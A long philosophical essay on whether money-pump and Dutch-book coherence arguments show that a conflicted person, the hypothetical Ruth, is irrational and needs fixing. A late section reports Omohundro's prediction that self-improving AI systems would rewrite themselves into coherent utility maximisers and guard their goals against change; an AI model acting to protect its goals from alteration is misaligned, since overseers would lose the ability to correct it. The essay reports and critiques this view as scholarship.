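# Do coherence arguments show that a conflicted person is irrational and needs fixing?

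## What money pumps and Dutch books are, and what they are asked to show

Money-pump and Dutch-book arguments come from decision theory, the study of how people should choose and how confident they should be when they are uncertain. A money-pump argument concerns a person whose preferences do not fit together, and a Dutch-book argument concerns a person whose degrees of belief do not. Each describes a series of trades or bets that the person would accept one by one but that together leave them worse off for certain. Defenders such as Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), conclude that a rational person's preferences and degrees of belief must be coherent, meaning that they satisfy certain formal rules of consistency. Philosophers and economists built these arguments for idealized agents, and it is disputed whether they apply to actual people, who are often undecided or conflicted.

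Ruth, a hypothetical law graduate, also plays the cello well enough to make a living from it. A law firm has offered her a job, and so has an orchestra. Some weeks she is sure she wants the law, until she pictures the cello in its case. She has an inner conflict, in that the things she wants pull her toward options she cannot combine. Is that a fault of reason, as believing a contradiction would be, or does it come with caring about more than one thing? It depends on what kind of conflict she has, because the word "torn" covers several different conditions.

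### Preferences and the rules for them

A preference, in the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives, is a subjective comparison between two things. Ruth can prefer the law firm to the orchestra and still dislike both. Theorists usually start from the relation "at least as preferred as" and define the others from it:

- Ruth **strictly prefers** law to music if she ranks law at least as high as music and does not rank music at least as high as law.
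- She is **indifferent** if she ranks each at least as high as the other.
- She has a **preferential gap** if she ranks neither at least as high as the other.

Indifference and a gap look much alike from outside, since Ruth might take either job in both cases. *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes them by the effect of a small bonus or loss, which would settle Ruth's choice if she were indifferent but need not if she had a gap.

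Three rules matter most for what follows. *Completeness* requires that, for any two options, the person either ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. *Transitivity* requires that if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C. *Acyclicity* rules out any chain of strict preferences that leads back to its start, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

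Transitivity is more demanding than acyclicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later cup one grain sweeter than the one before. A drinker who cannot taste one grain may be indifferent between every cup and the next, yet clearly prefer the first cup to the last. She satisfies acyclicity because she has no circle of strict preferences. She violates transitivity because her indifference between each cup and the next should make her indifferent between the first and the last.

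Completeness and transitivity, together with two further rules about gambles, imply Expected Utility Theory, the theory that a rational person ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average utility of their outcomes. Gustafsson aims to defend all four rules with money pumps or similar arguments.

### A simple money pump

Suppose that Ruth gets a third offer, to teach the cello at a school. She cares about income, artistic satisfaction and free time, and the three jobs do differently on each:

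| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Law | Orchestra | Teaching |
| Artistic satisfaction | Orchestra | Teaching | Law |
| Free time | Teaching | Law | Orchestra |

Ruth compares the jobs two at a time and prefers whichever does better on two of the three counts. Law beats the orchestra on income and free time. The orchestra beats teaching on income and artistic satisfaction. Teaching beats law on artistic satisfaction and free time. She therefore prefers law to the orchestra, the orchestra to teaching, and teaching to law, which is a cycle. Gustafsson notes that May published an example of this form in 1954, and that majority voting can produce the same kind of cycle in a group.

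Suppose Ruth holds the law contract, and a recruiter who acts for all three employers offers her some trades. For $1, he will swap her law contract for the teaching contract. She prefers teaching to law, so she pays. She pays another $1 to swap teaching for the orchestra, and a third to swap the orchestra for law. She now has the law contract she started with and $3 less, and the recruiter can offer her the same trades again.

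The trick works only if each dollar is too small to reverse a preference, even after the earlier payments. Rabinowicz (2014) spells out this condition for the general case in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*. In Ruth's case, she must prefer teaching less $1 to law, the orchestra less $2 to teaching less $1, and law less $3 to the orchestra less $2. Gustafsson defends the idea that there is always some such price, because anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin and should be willing to give up something for it. The payments must also be in something Ruth values, since a person who does not care about money is not irrational to lose it. The recruiter could charge her in hours of cello practice instead.

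By Gustafsson's definition, a money-pump argument must show that an otherwise rational person would, in some possible situation, pay for what she could have kept for free *even though she knew in advance what decisions she faced*. The simple pump doesn't show this, because a person who sees all three offers coming can refuse one of them. Defenders have responded by redesigning the sequence of offers.

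The example goes back to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, who credit it to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. Their Mr. S. can become a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers the higher rank when the difference in salary is $500, and the higher salary when the difference is $1,000. His department head then takes $25 from him for each change of post. Their main complaint was that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally, not that he loses money to bribes. They held that a rational choice is one to which the chooser prefers no alternative, and whichever post Mr. S. picks, he prefers another. The name "money pump" came ten years later, in a paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

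### A simple Dutch book

A Dutch book exploits a person's beliefs. Suppose Ruth is 60% sure that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% sure that it will not. Theorists assume that degrees of belief set the prices at which a person would bet. Ruth's fair price for a bet that pays $10 if it rains is therefore $6, and she would buy or sell the bet at that price. Her fair price for a bet that pays $10 if it stays dry is also $6, and a bookmaker sells her both bets at these prices.

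| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain, costing $6 | +$4 | −$6 |
| Bet on no rain, costing $6 | −$6 | +$4 |
| Both together | −$2 | −$2 |

Ruth has paid $12 for a pair of bets that returns exactly $10 whatever the weather. She broke the law that the probabilities of a statement and its denial add up to 1. Hers add up to 1.2, and the excess of 0.2 times the $10 stake is her $2 loss. In principle, any excess produces a sure loss, however small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a person who is 51% sure of a statement and 51% sure of its denial, pays $1.02 for two $1 bets and loses two cents.

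Ruth would also lose money if her probabilities added up to less than 100%. If she were 40% sure of rain and 40% sure of no rain, the bookmaker would buy the bets from her at $4 each, so she would take in $8 and pay out $10. Rabinowicz notes that a person whose betting prices obey the laws of probability is not open to any Dutch book in which she receives all the bets at once. He also states that the set-up assumes that Ruth bets in line with her beliefs, that a few dollars are worth about the same to her anywhere in the range of amounts involved, and that the bookmaker knows nothing she doesn't.

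The idea comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote in "Truth and Probability" (1926) that anyone who violated the laws of probability could have "a book made against him by a cunning bettor". He made the remark in passing, and scholars still disagree about what he meant to show by it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

"Incoherent" can mean two things. The philosopher Hajek applies the word to the beliefs of anyone who is susceptible to a Dutch book, so on his usage incoherent people are exploitable by definition. If it means only that a person's attitudes break the formal rules, then an argument is needed to show that incoherent people are exploitable, and the examples of the recruiter and the bookmaker are meant to supply one.

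### Five things that people call inner conflict

Ruth's indecision could be any of several things, and they stand in different relations to the rules.

She might have **cyclic preferences**, like those over the three jobs. This is the condition against which the simple money pump works.

Ruth might have a **preferential gap** between law and music. On the account in *Money-Pump Arguments*, she has one only if she would still rank neither job at least as high as the other when she compared them, so a person who has not yet compared two things has no gap. Collins therefore seems too quick to say, in *Rationality*, that someone who is torn between two holiday destinations or two possible spouses and cannot decide breaches completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes incompleteness that reflection could resolve in exactly one way, in several ways, or not at all. Its examples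 of the last kind include choosing between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

Her preferences might change over time. If she prefers law at twenty-five and music at thirty-five, each ranking can satisfy every rule on its own. Davidson and colleagues remove the apparent inconsistency by treating an option at one time and the same option at a later time as two different alternatives. But a person makes any two choices at different times, so a defender of Mr. S. could always claim that he had changed his mind in between, and nobody could ever show that his preferences were cyclic. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest treating a preference as a lasting disposition for which particular choices are evidence. Some proposed rules do govern how attitudes change. One of them, Reflection, requires a person's present beliefs to agree with the beliefs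 she expects to hold later, and Rabinowicz works through a Dutch book, spread over time, against someone who breaks it.

Her preferences might **vary with context or wording**. Suppose a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to going mountaineering, and going mountaineering to staying at home. He has the last preference because staying at home when he could go mountaineering would make him a coward. These preferences form a cycle if we describe his options only by place. The cycle disappears if we count "at home, as a coward" and "at home, but not as a coward" as different outcomes. *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses this case and counts outcomes as different only where it is rationally permissible to care about the difference. Without some such limit, anyone could explain away any inconsistency by describing the options more finely. Finer description helps less when only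 the wording changes, as from "a 10% chance of losing the job" to "a 90% chance of keeping it", because the outcome stays the same.

Finally, the conflict might be between **parts** of her. A part is a want, value or subsystem within a person that theorists model as if it had preferences of its own. Ruth's concerns for income, for art and for free time are parts. Each has an orderly ranking of the three jobs, and the cycle arose only because she combined the rankings by majority vote. If she had ranked one job above another only when all three parts did, she would have had no cycle, but a gap between every two jobs.

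### Being torn and being incoherent

Parts that disagree need not produce any breach of the rules at all. Suppose that Ruth gives each job points for each thing she cares about, and adds them up:

| | Income | Art | Free time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| Orchestra | 4 | 9 | 1 | 14 |
| Teaching | 2 | 6 | 5 | 13 |

The jobs rank the same as before on income, art and free time, so Ruth's conflict is the same. But she now ranks the jobs by their totals, and a ranking by totals cannot be circular. She puts law first, the orchestra second and teaching third, so when the recruiter offers to swap her law contract for teaching, she turns him down. Her preferences are coherent, though she may still lie awake over the choice, because the totals are close and taking the law job means giving up most of what she wanted from music.

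A person can also be incoherent without feeling any conflict. Gustafsson describes someone who drinks coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. He cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, so in those comparisons he prefers less sugar for his health. He can taste the difference between one and three, and he prefers three because it is sweeter. He therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one, and could go on like that for years without hesitating. Inner conflict and incoherence can each occur without the other, and money pumps and Dutch books bear directly only on incoherence.

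### The four steps from exploitation to repair

Someone who wants to conclude from these examples that a conflicted person needs fixing has to establish four separate claims about her:

1. She could be exploited: in some possible situation she would accept a sure loss.
2. Because of that, she is irrational.
3. Because she is irrational, she has reason to change.
4. Because she has reason to change, someone else may change her.

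A person can accept any one of these claims and deny the next. For example, you can accept that someone is exploitable and deny that she is irrational. People lose money for many reasons, and Gustafsson grants that losing to someone who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality. But in *Money-Pump Arguments* he argues that if a set of preferences would force a person to violate a requirement of reason in one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation, however unlikely she is to meet the recruiter. His reason is that being rational cannot be a matter of luck. Rabinowicz accepts that the schemes work, but argues that, setting aside people who make logical mistakes or do not mind losing, they succeed only against someone who decides on each offer separately. He concludes that they support only the advice to satisfy these rules if you are going to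 decide that way.

A person can also be irrational without having a reason to change. The argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* is not meant to show that acyclic preferences are useful, or that cyclic ones are likely to have bad effects. Ruth might therefore agree that her preferences are irrational and still ask what she would gain by spending a month putting them in order.

Ruth may have excellent reason to practise the cello more, but that doesn't give her neighbour the right to make her. Davidson and colleagues remarked in 1955 that psychoanalysis could be regarded as a technique for discovering preferences and for turning irrational patterns of value into rational ones. A patient who books an appointment has asked for that. If a friend, an employer or an AI assistant did the same to Ruth unasked, they would need a further justification, presumably one about consent or authority, which facts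 about trades and bets don't provide.

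## The case that incoherent preferences are irrational

Ruth could agree that the recruiter would make money out of her and still see nothing wrong with her preferences. No recruiter has ever made her such a series of offers, and she doesn't expect one to.

Gustafsson's argument applies even if no one ever exploits the person. One of its premises, the Principle of Unexploitability, is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free. Another, the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, is that anyone whose preferences would lead them to make such a payment is irrational, whether or not they ever get the chance. Suppose Ruth has a twin with exactly the same preferences in another city, where the recruiter works, and the twin pays him $3 for nothing. If the twin is irrational and Ruth is not, then whether they are rational depends on where the recruiter works.

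Gustafsson can therefore set aside Pettigrew's objection that a person may think she is very unlikely ever to face such a scheme, and Parfit's objection that cyclic preferences can also have good effects. He also answers the complaint that the losses would be trivial, following the philosopher Frederic Schick in replying that any payment for what you could have kept is enough for the argument.

This defence won't persuade critics who think that being rational means coping well with the circumstances you actually meet. They have no reason to accept Preferential Invulnerability, and the example of the twins doesn't give them one, because the twin's preferences serve her badly in her circumstances while Ruth's serve her well enough in hers. So it would help to explain what is wrong with Ruth while the recruiter is still out of town.

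In a passage about beliefs, quoted in Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (2014), the philosopher David Lewis remarks that there aren't many crooked bookmakers around, and that you can refuse to do business with one if you see him coming. He thinks the problem is that a person open to a Dutch book has "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction". Ruth priced her two bets on the weather at $12 when she took them one by one, though she can see that the pair is worth $10. Her $2 loss is the difference between her two valuations, and on Lewis's reading it is a symptom of a contradiction in her opinions that exists whether or not anyone bets with her.

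Schick has an answer to this, which Rabinowicz accepts in *Money Pump with Foresight*. The value of a whole need not be the sum of the values of its parts, so Ruth can think each bet worth $6 and still refuse the pair. But the bet on no rain brings her $10 on a dry day and nothing on a wet one, whether or not she already holds a bet on rain, which pays nothing on a dry day. If she would pay $6 for it when she holds nothing but only $4 when she holds the bet on rain, she is putting two different prices on the same $10 on the same dry day. Schick's answer therefore doesn't seem to refute Lewis's reading, at least where a few dollars more or less don't change what a dollar is worth to her.

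Levy thinks parallel observations apply to money pumps. Ruth ranks teaching above law when she compares them directly, but she also ranks law above the orchestra and the orchestra above teaching, which implies the opposite. She can hold only one job, so there is no package of jobs whose price could reveal the conflict, and the case against her cycle depends more on the trades themselves.

### The foresight objection

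Schick pointed out in 1986 that a person who foresees such trades can stop trading, and defenders of the argument have to allow that Ruth foresees them.

Suppose the recruiter tells Ruth his whole plan in advance. He will make the same three $1 offers, first teaching, then the orchestra, then law, and he will leave for good as soon as she turns one down. Ruth's best way to decide is to work backward from the last offer, which decision theorists call *backward induction*.

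1. *The offer of law.* If she got this far, she would hold the orchestra contract and have paid $2. She prefers law less $3 to the orchestra less $2, so she would accept.
2. *The offer of the orchestra.* Here she would hold the teaching contract and have paid $1. If she accepted, she would go on to accept law as well and end up with law less $3. If she refused, she would keep teaching less $1. She prefers that even to the law contract she started with, let alone to the same contract less $3. So she would refuse.
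3. *The offer of teaching.* This is the one she actually faces first. If she accepts, she will stop there and end up with teaching less $1. If she refuses, she keeps law. She prefers teaching less $1, so she accepts.

Ruth trades once and stops. She has paid a dollar for a job she prefers to the one she had, and nobody has exploited her. Rabinowicz shows that this holds for a cycle of any length and for any number of rounds the recruiter plans. A person who correctly foresees where her first trade will lead makes it only if she prefers that outcome to keeping what she has.

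By the 1990s many philosophers thought the money pump argument failed because a person who reasons backward escapes the pump. McClennen argued this in 1990 and Rabinowicz in 1995, but in the autumn of 1997 Rabinowicz found that he and McClennen had overlooked a possibility.

### An exploiter who repeats his offers

Rabinowicz changes the scheme above in only one way, which is that Ruth can no longer end it by saying no. The recruiter makes exactly three offers, and if Ruth refuses one, he repeats it in the next round. The outcome depends only on how many times she says yes. With no trades she keeps law, with one she has teaching minus $1, with two the orchestra minus $2, and with three she is back at law, minus $3.

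Ruth again knows all this and reasons backward. The table lists every position she could be in, starting from the last round, and where she would end up after each answer.

| Round | She holds | If she accepts, she ends with | If she refuses, she ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Orchestra, −$2 | Law, −$3 | Orchestra, −$2 |
| 3 | Teaching, −$1 | Orchestra, −$2 | Teaching, −$1 |
| 3 | Law | Teaching, −$1 | Law |
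| 2 | Teaching, −$1 | Law, −$3 | Orchestra, −$2 |
| 2 | Law | Orchestra, −$2 | Teaching, −$1 |
| 1 | Law | Law, −$3 | Orchestra, −$2 |

In every row she prefers the result of accepting. In round 3 this follows directly from her cyclic preferences. In round 2 she knows that she will accept whatever she is offered in round 3, so refusing now would leave her one trade behind, with the job she likes less. The same reasoning applies in round 1. She accepts all three trades knowing where they lead, and pays $3 for the contract she started with. Rabinowicz proves by induction that this works for a cycle of any length and any number of rounds, as long as the payments never grow large enough to reverse a preference.

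Ruth's foresight doesn't help her here, because a refusal no longer secures what she has. It only postpones the next trade.

This reasoning has a gap. In the row where Ruth reaches round 2 still holding law, she must have refused in round 1, when the method required her to accept. It is unclear why she should assume that, having ignored the method once, she will follow it from then on. Gustafsson shows what can happen if she doesn't assume this. Suppose Ruth predicts that, if she took the teaching contract, she would refuse every later offer. Accepting in round 1 then leads to teaching less $1, while refusing leads to the orchestra less $2, which she prefers, so she ought to refuse. Accepting is therefore irrational, and she would refuse the later offers only after that irrational move, when nothing obliges her to trust herself to follow the method. She ends up with the orchestra contract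 and has not paid for something she already had.

Rabinowicz answers this kind of worry by saying that in a short series the agent could treat a single lapse as a slip and go on trusting herself. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, replies that this won't hold for everyone. Someone only weakly convinced of her own rationality might lose that conviction after one slip, and two refusals in a row would look more like a disposition than a coincidence.

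### Two pumps that need less trust

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz later avoided the problem with a scheme that Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump. Ruth holds the law contract. The recruiter first asks for $1 to leave her alone with it. If she won't pay, he offers to swap law for the orchestra for free. If she turns that down, he offers to swap law for teaching, also for free. He makes no more offers after that, or after she accepts one.

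If Ruth got to the teaching offer, she would accept, because she prefers teaching to law. At the orchestra offer she would therefore be choosing between the orchestra and teaching, and she would take the orchestra. So when he asks for the dollar, she is choosing between law less $1 and the orchestra. She prefers law less $1, so she pays, although she could have kept the contract for free by refusing three times.

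Unlike the others, this scheme ends as soon as Ruth pays. Gustafsson therefore needs to assume only that she stays rational, and trusts herself to, at points she can reach without an irrational choice. Suppose she could reach the teaching offer that way. She would accept it, and would have known this when she turned down the orchestra. But she prefers the orchestra to teaching, so turning it down was irrational, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose she could reach the orchestra offer without an irrational choice. By the same reasoning she would have to accept it, and would have known this when she refused to pay the dollar. Since she prefers law less $1 to the orchestra, refusing to pay was irrational. Her only rational choice is to pay at the start. Gustafsson adds that if her preferences don't change when every option gains the same small sum, a longer version of the scheme would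 make her pay more than $1,000,000.

Some critics of this pump say that Ruth never had the chance to keep law for free, since she can't make her later self turn down the orchestra and teaching, so paying the dollar was sensible. Gustafsson agrees that it was sensible given her preferences, but replies that he is criticizing the preferences themselves. She can't rely on her later self because that self has the same cyclic preferences.

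Ahmed defends the person with cyclic preferences differently. He suggests that she follow a rule he calls self-regulation, which is to avoid, where possible, any option that may lead to an outcome she would never have picked from the full list. Ruth would never pick law less $1 from a list that included law, so she would refuse to pay. Gustafsson answers that the argument by contradiction still applies to her. He also describes a pump that works even if she follows the rule. Suppose Ruth holds a ticket in a lottery that gives her law, the orchestra or teaching, each with a one-third chance. The recruiter offers to leave her alone for $1. If she refuses, he will wait for the draw and then offer her, for $2, the job she prefers to the one she has won. She knows that she will accept, paying for teaching if she wins law, for the orchestra if she wins teaching, and for law if she wins the orchestra.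 Refusing now therefore leaves her with the same lottery less $2, and paying now leaves her with it less $1. Both are worse than the ticket she has, so self-regulation gives her no reason to avoid one rather than the other, and she pays the dollar.

Dougherty's own scheme doesn't rely on backward induction. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She owns one pint of each. A seller offers her a pint of strawberry for her vanilla and a little money, a pint of chocolate for a pint of strawberry, and a pint of vanilla for a pint of chocolate. Each trade gets her a flavour she prefers to the one she gives up, whatever she does about the other two offers. For example, if she refuses the strawberry and accepts the other two offers, she ends with two pints of vanilla, one of chocolate and all her money. If she accepts all three, she ends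 with one pint of each and less money, which she prefers because she has swapped a pint of vanilla and a little money for a pint of strawberry. So it makes sense for her to accept each trade even if she has no idea what she will do next. But after all three trades, she has the ice cream she started with and less money.

Dougherty acknowledges limits to his argument. It works only if Jones's preferences between flavours stay the same however much ice cream she owns, and only if accepting one offer doesn't cause her to accept or refuse another. It doesn't apply to cycles among things that a person can't have at the same time. Ruth can't work as a lawyer, a cellist and a teacher at once, so the argument doesn't show that she is irrational.

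The Upfront Money Pump seems to me the strongest of these schemes against someone like Ruth. But it assumes that only the outcomes still open should count at each offer, which Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. Someone who chooses a plan at the start and keeps to it doesn't decide that way. Rabinowicz, who helped build the pump, doubts that being exploitable over time proves anyone irrational, and regards coherence as a safeguard for people who make decisions one at a time.

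### Can the argument do without trades?

A defender might drop the trades if they cause so much trouble. Gustafsson tried this in 2013, reviving Davidson and colleagues' complaint that Mr. S. prefers another post to whichever one he picks. If Mr. S. has to take one of the three posts in a single choice, he has no series of offers to foresee and no plan to keep, so Gustafsson argued that the usual objections were irrelevant.

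Levy replies that a version of the old objections still applies. Mr. S.'s preferences are over pairs of posts, and they need not determine what he prefers among three. Gustafsson had answered this by stipulating that Mr. S. must choose something. Levy points out that having to choose doesn't guarantee that he will be dissatisfied with his choice, which would follow only if his pairwise preferences carried over to the choice among three.

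For many people, these arguments don't carry over. Levy gives the example of a traveller whose preferences among home, Rome and the mountains form a cycle because he would feel like a coward if he stayed at home instead of climbing. When all three are on offer, he can happily go to Rome, since nobody would call that cowardly. Levy argues that this kind of dependence on context is common, so the threat of an unsatisfying choice is rare, much as swindlers are rare. When the threat does arise, a person can escape it without giving up the cycle, for instance by picking at random instead of following his pairwise preferences, just as a person who sees a swindler coming can walk away.

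In Ruth's case, for example, the count of wins that gives her the cycle is a tie when all three jobs are available. Rabinowicz notes that people have often suggested treating all the options in such a case as equally worthy of choice. He calls a cycle *benign* if the person can still choose rationally from the whole set, and *vicious* if she can't. The one-shot argument works only against vicious cycles. The pump with repeated offers works against both, because the recruiter only ever asks Ruth to choose between two options, and she has a definite preference between any two. So a defender who drops the trades loses the part of the argument that applies to people like Ruth.

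### Losses without an exploiter

Another argument that needs no swindler is that incoherent preferences waste resources. Suppose one ward of a hospital spends $1 million for each life it saves, and another spends $100,000. If the hospital moves $1 million from the first ward to the second, one person dies who would have lived and ten people live who would have died. The hospital saves nine more lives for the same money.

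Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, develops an argument of this kind in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He borrows an example from a 2000 psychology experiment, in which a hospital administrator named Robert must decide whether to spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Most of the subjects were angry with Robert for even considering the question. Yudkowsky observes that some of those other needs also save lives. He imagines that Robert has $100 million and a list of options, including $10,000 of training for nurses that is expected to save a hundred lives and a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three. If Robert pays for the transplant instead of ten such machines, he gives up thirty lives to save one.

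Yudkowsky draws a general result from this. Suppose Robert cares only about the number of lives he saves. He could then have saved more lives with the same budget unless there is some price per life, say $500,000, such that he took the options that cost less per life and turned down those that cost more.

Yudkowsky qualifies this result in several ways. Robert may have to accept a worse rate when a better option doesn't fit his remaining budget. If he has $4 million left, he can't buy 15 lives for $5 million and may have to settle for 8 lives for $4 million. He also doesn't need to have any price in mind. If he accepts everything under $500,000 a life and rejects everything over $600,000, and there is nothing in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 describe his behaviour equally well. And the result doesn't establish what a life is worth, or whether he should value a child's life above a grandparent's.

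He extends the argument to someone who wants more than one thing. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost three apples and gained nothing. Her partners may all have been honest. She lost because she gave four apples for each orange and later traded oranges away for two apples and for three.

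People do this with time and money. Suppose Ruth takes a $60 taxi to save an hour, and the next day spends an hour crossing town to save $20 on cello strings. If she had taken the bus and bought the strings at the corner shop, she would have spent the same time and been $40 better off. Or suppose she turns down a $10 prescription that would spare her three days of illness, and spends $100 on a treatment that spares her one. Reversing those two decisions would give her two more days of health and save her $90. If Ruth wants free time, health and money, she has less of what she wants than she could have had, and she can see this without any principle about possible situations.

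The comparison with the hospital holds only if each hour is worth the same to her. The taxi may have saved her an hour at midnight in the rain, and she may have enjoyed crossing town in the sun. If so, the hours she bought and sold were different goods, and both prices can be right. The comparison also fails if she can't make the exchange, for example because her employer pays for taxis but not for strings. Finding and correcting every mismatch would also take time, and Yudkowsky himself says that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute in complicated problems.

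The comparison fails most completely for the conflict that keeps Ruth awake. If she becomes a lawyer, she gives up music for income only once. She makes no other decision that trades music for income at a different rate, so nobody can point to a rearrangement that would have given her more of both. Robert could be wrong about his spending because he had one aim and hundreds of purchases, but a person with several aims and a single large choice can be completely torn without wasting anything.

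This argument therefore applies to fewer people than Gustafsson's does. It implies that someone is irrational only if she has actually made the mismatched trades, whereas Gustafsson's applies to preferences that nobody may ever act on. One reason he requires an exploiter is that, as he notes, in some problems with an infinite series of offers, even a person with perfectly coherent preferences can make a series of choices that turns out worse than another she could have made. If that alone were a sign of irrationality, everyone would count as irrational. This difficulty doesn't arise for Robert, because his list of options is finite.

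### From finding the fault to repairing it

If incoherence makes an agent lose things it wants, we would naturally expect the agent to do something about it. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would do so unless their designers took steps to prevent it. He predicted that systems able to improve themselves would clarify their goals, write them down as utility functions (which assign numerical scores to outcomes) and try to behave like the rational agents of economic theory.

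In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short talk, Steve Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. She will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ever improving her position by her own standards. Competitors have an incentive to find such weaknesses and take money from people who have them, he argues, so markets push agents toward rational behaviour, and natural selection does something similar to species. But markets and natural selection act only on weaknesses that some competitor is exploiting at the time. An AI that can examine its own structure would look for every weakness, and would have an incentive to remove them all if that were "not too expensive in terms of resources".

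That condition matters. Gustafsson can ignore how likely a money pump is because he is asking what reason requires. But Omohundro is predicting what an agent will do, and an agent busy with its goals has little to gain from repairing a weakness that nobody will ever exploit, unless the repair takes almost no effort. That might be true for a program that can rewrite its own code, but Ruth would have to think, talk to a friend, or spend a month on it.

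It is also unclear which preference the agent should give up. In the same talk, Omohundro argues that AI systems will guard their goals against change, since a system with altered goals would act against its present ones. But an agent with cyclic preferences can't become coherent without changing at least one of them. He refers his audience to the paper for how irrational systems become rational, and remarks that irrationality in a whole often comes from a conflict between parts that are each rational. That fits Ruth, who ranks the jobs consistently when she considers income, art or free time alone, but it doesn't settle which of these concerns should give way.

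Omohundro doesn't extend his prediction of complete self-repair to people. He does treat market pressure as acting on any agent, including people. He cites the human self-improvement industry, then worth $8 billion, as evidence that self-improvement is hard to prevent, but he doesn't advise anyone to make their preferences coherent.

Yudkowsky applies the arguments to people as well as to advanced AI. He presents them as reasons to use expected utility and probability when thinking about good decisions, and his main examples are a person ordering pizza and a man running a hospital. He argues that people would do well to avoid choices like paying a penny to go round in a circle of pizza toppings. Someone who does this must have had some better way to choose, because she could at least have kept the slice and the penny. He adds that this doesn't tell her which toppings to like. Any of the six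 possible rankings of three toppings would stop the loss.

He is more cautious about AI than Omohundro. He suggests that a powerful AI will look coherent to people if they can't see it defeating its own purposes, even if it has inconsistencies too subtle for them to notice. He does not explicitly say that an AI will find and repair its own inconsistencies.

The essay *There are no coherence theorems* describes the usual form of this inference. Proponents say that theorems show that an agent which can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose strategies that are worse for it than others it could have chosen. They infer that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be coherent, because such agents won't choose those strategies. The essay denies that any such theorems exist. Completeness is the most contested rule, because a person with a preferential gap has no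 cycle of preferences for a recruiter to exploit. Gustafsson therefore needs a separate money pump for her case.

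## The case that the arguments apply only to people who decide piece by piece

In every scheme so far, the recruiter or the bookmaker asks for one answer at a time. Suppose the recruiter who repeats his offers instead gives Ruth a form listing all eight ways of answering yes or no in his three rounds, with the contract and the bill that each would leave her. She must choose one line and abide by it. She may find it hard to choose between law, teaching less $1 and the orchestra less $2, because whichever she picks, she prefers one of the other two. But she won't choose three yeses, which would leave her with law less $3, when three noes would leave her with law and no bill. A form would also protect her from the bookmaker. Its four lines would be the bet on rain, the bet on no rain, both and neither, and she can see that the two bets together cost $12 and return $10.

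Rabinowicz thinks the standard schemes all have this weakness. He considers a person who makes no mistakes in logic or arithmetic and would rather be better off than worse off. He argues that a bookmaker who knows no more than she does can exploit her only if she is *disunified*, which means that she decides on each offer separately. A *unified* person makes a single choice among all the combinations of answers. A disunified person can still look ahead. When the recruiter repeated his offers, Ruth correctly predicted every answer she would give. She lost because she treated her later answers as facts to predict instead of settling them all at the start.

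One kind of Dutch book seems to be an exception because it takes only one bet, so there is nothing to decide separately. Someone who is 110% sure that it will either rain or not rain would pay up to $11 for a bet that pays $10 either way, and at that price she is certain to lose $1. But she would buy it only if she failed to see that one or the other must happen, or if she didn't mind losing, and Rabinowicz has already set such people aside. He supports the general claim with examples and doesn't say that he has proved it.

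If he is right, the arguments give Ruth a reason to get rid of her cycle only if she is going to decide on offers as they come. This doesn't mean that cycles are harmless or that any set of beliefs will do. In *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, an earlier paper on the same dispute, Rabinowicz accepts that transitivity and the laws of probability have a strong claim to be requirements of reason. But he thinks that showing they are requirements takes an argument that doesn't rely on sure losses.

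### Deciding at one sitting and deciding over years

How much the advice matters to a person depends on how hard it would be for her to decide on her offers together. When she gets all the offers at once, this takes almost no effort. To lose to the bookmaker, Ruth would have to consider the bet on rain while ignoring the bet on no rain offered with it. Rabinowicz compares this to wearing blinkers, and doubts that it happens much outside theory.

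*Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning*, a philosophy blog post, gives an everyday example of the mistake. You believe that a car is two years old, which is some reason to pay £5,000 for it, and that it has done 200,000 miles, which is some reason to sell it for £500 as soon as you own it. If you act on one belief at a time, you lose £4,500, though there is nothing wrong with either belief. You can avoid the loss by considering both beliefs before you buy.

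Brian Skyrms, a philosopher of probability, suggested that anyone who falls for a one-time Dutch book must be logically confused as well as disunified, since she likes the bets when she sees them separately but dislikes them when she sees them together. Rabinowicz replies with Schick's point that a package need not be worth the sum of its parts. For someone who can have only one piece of cutlery, a knife is better than a fork, but for someone who already has a knife, a fork is better than a second knife. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* traces the same objection to a 1978 paper by Henry Kyburg, eight years before Schick made it prominent.

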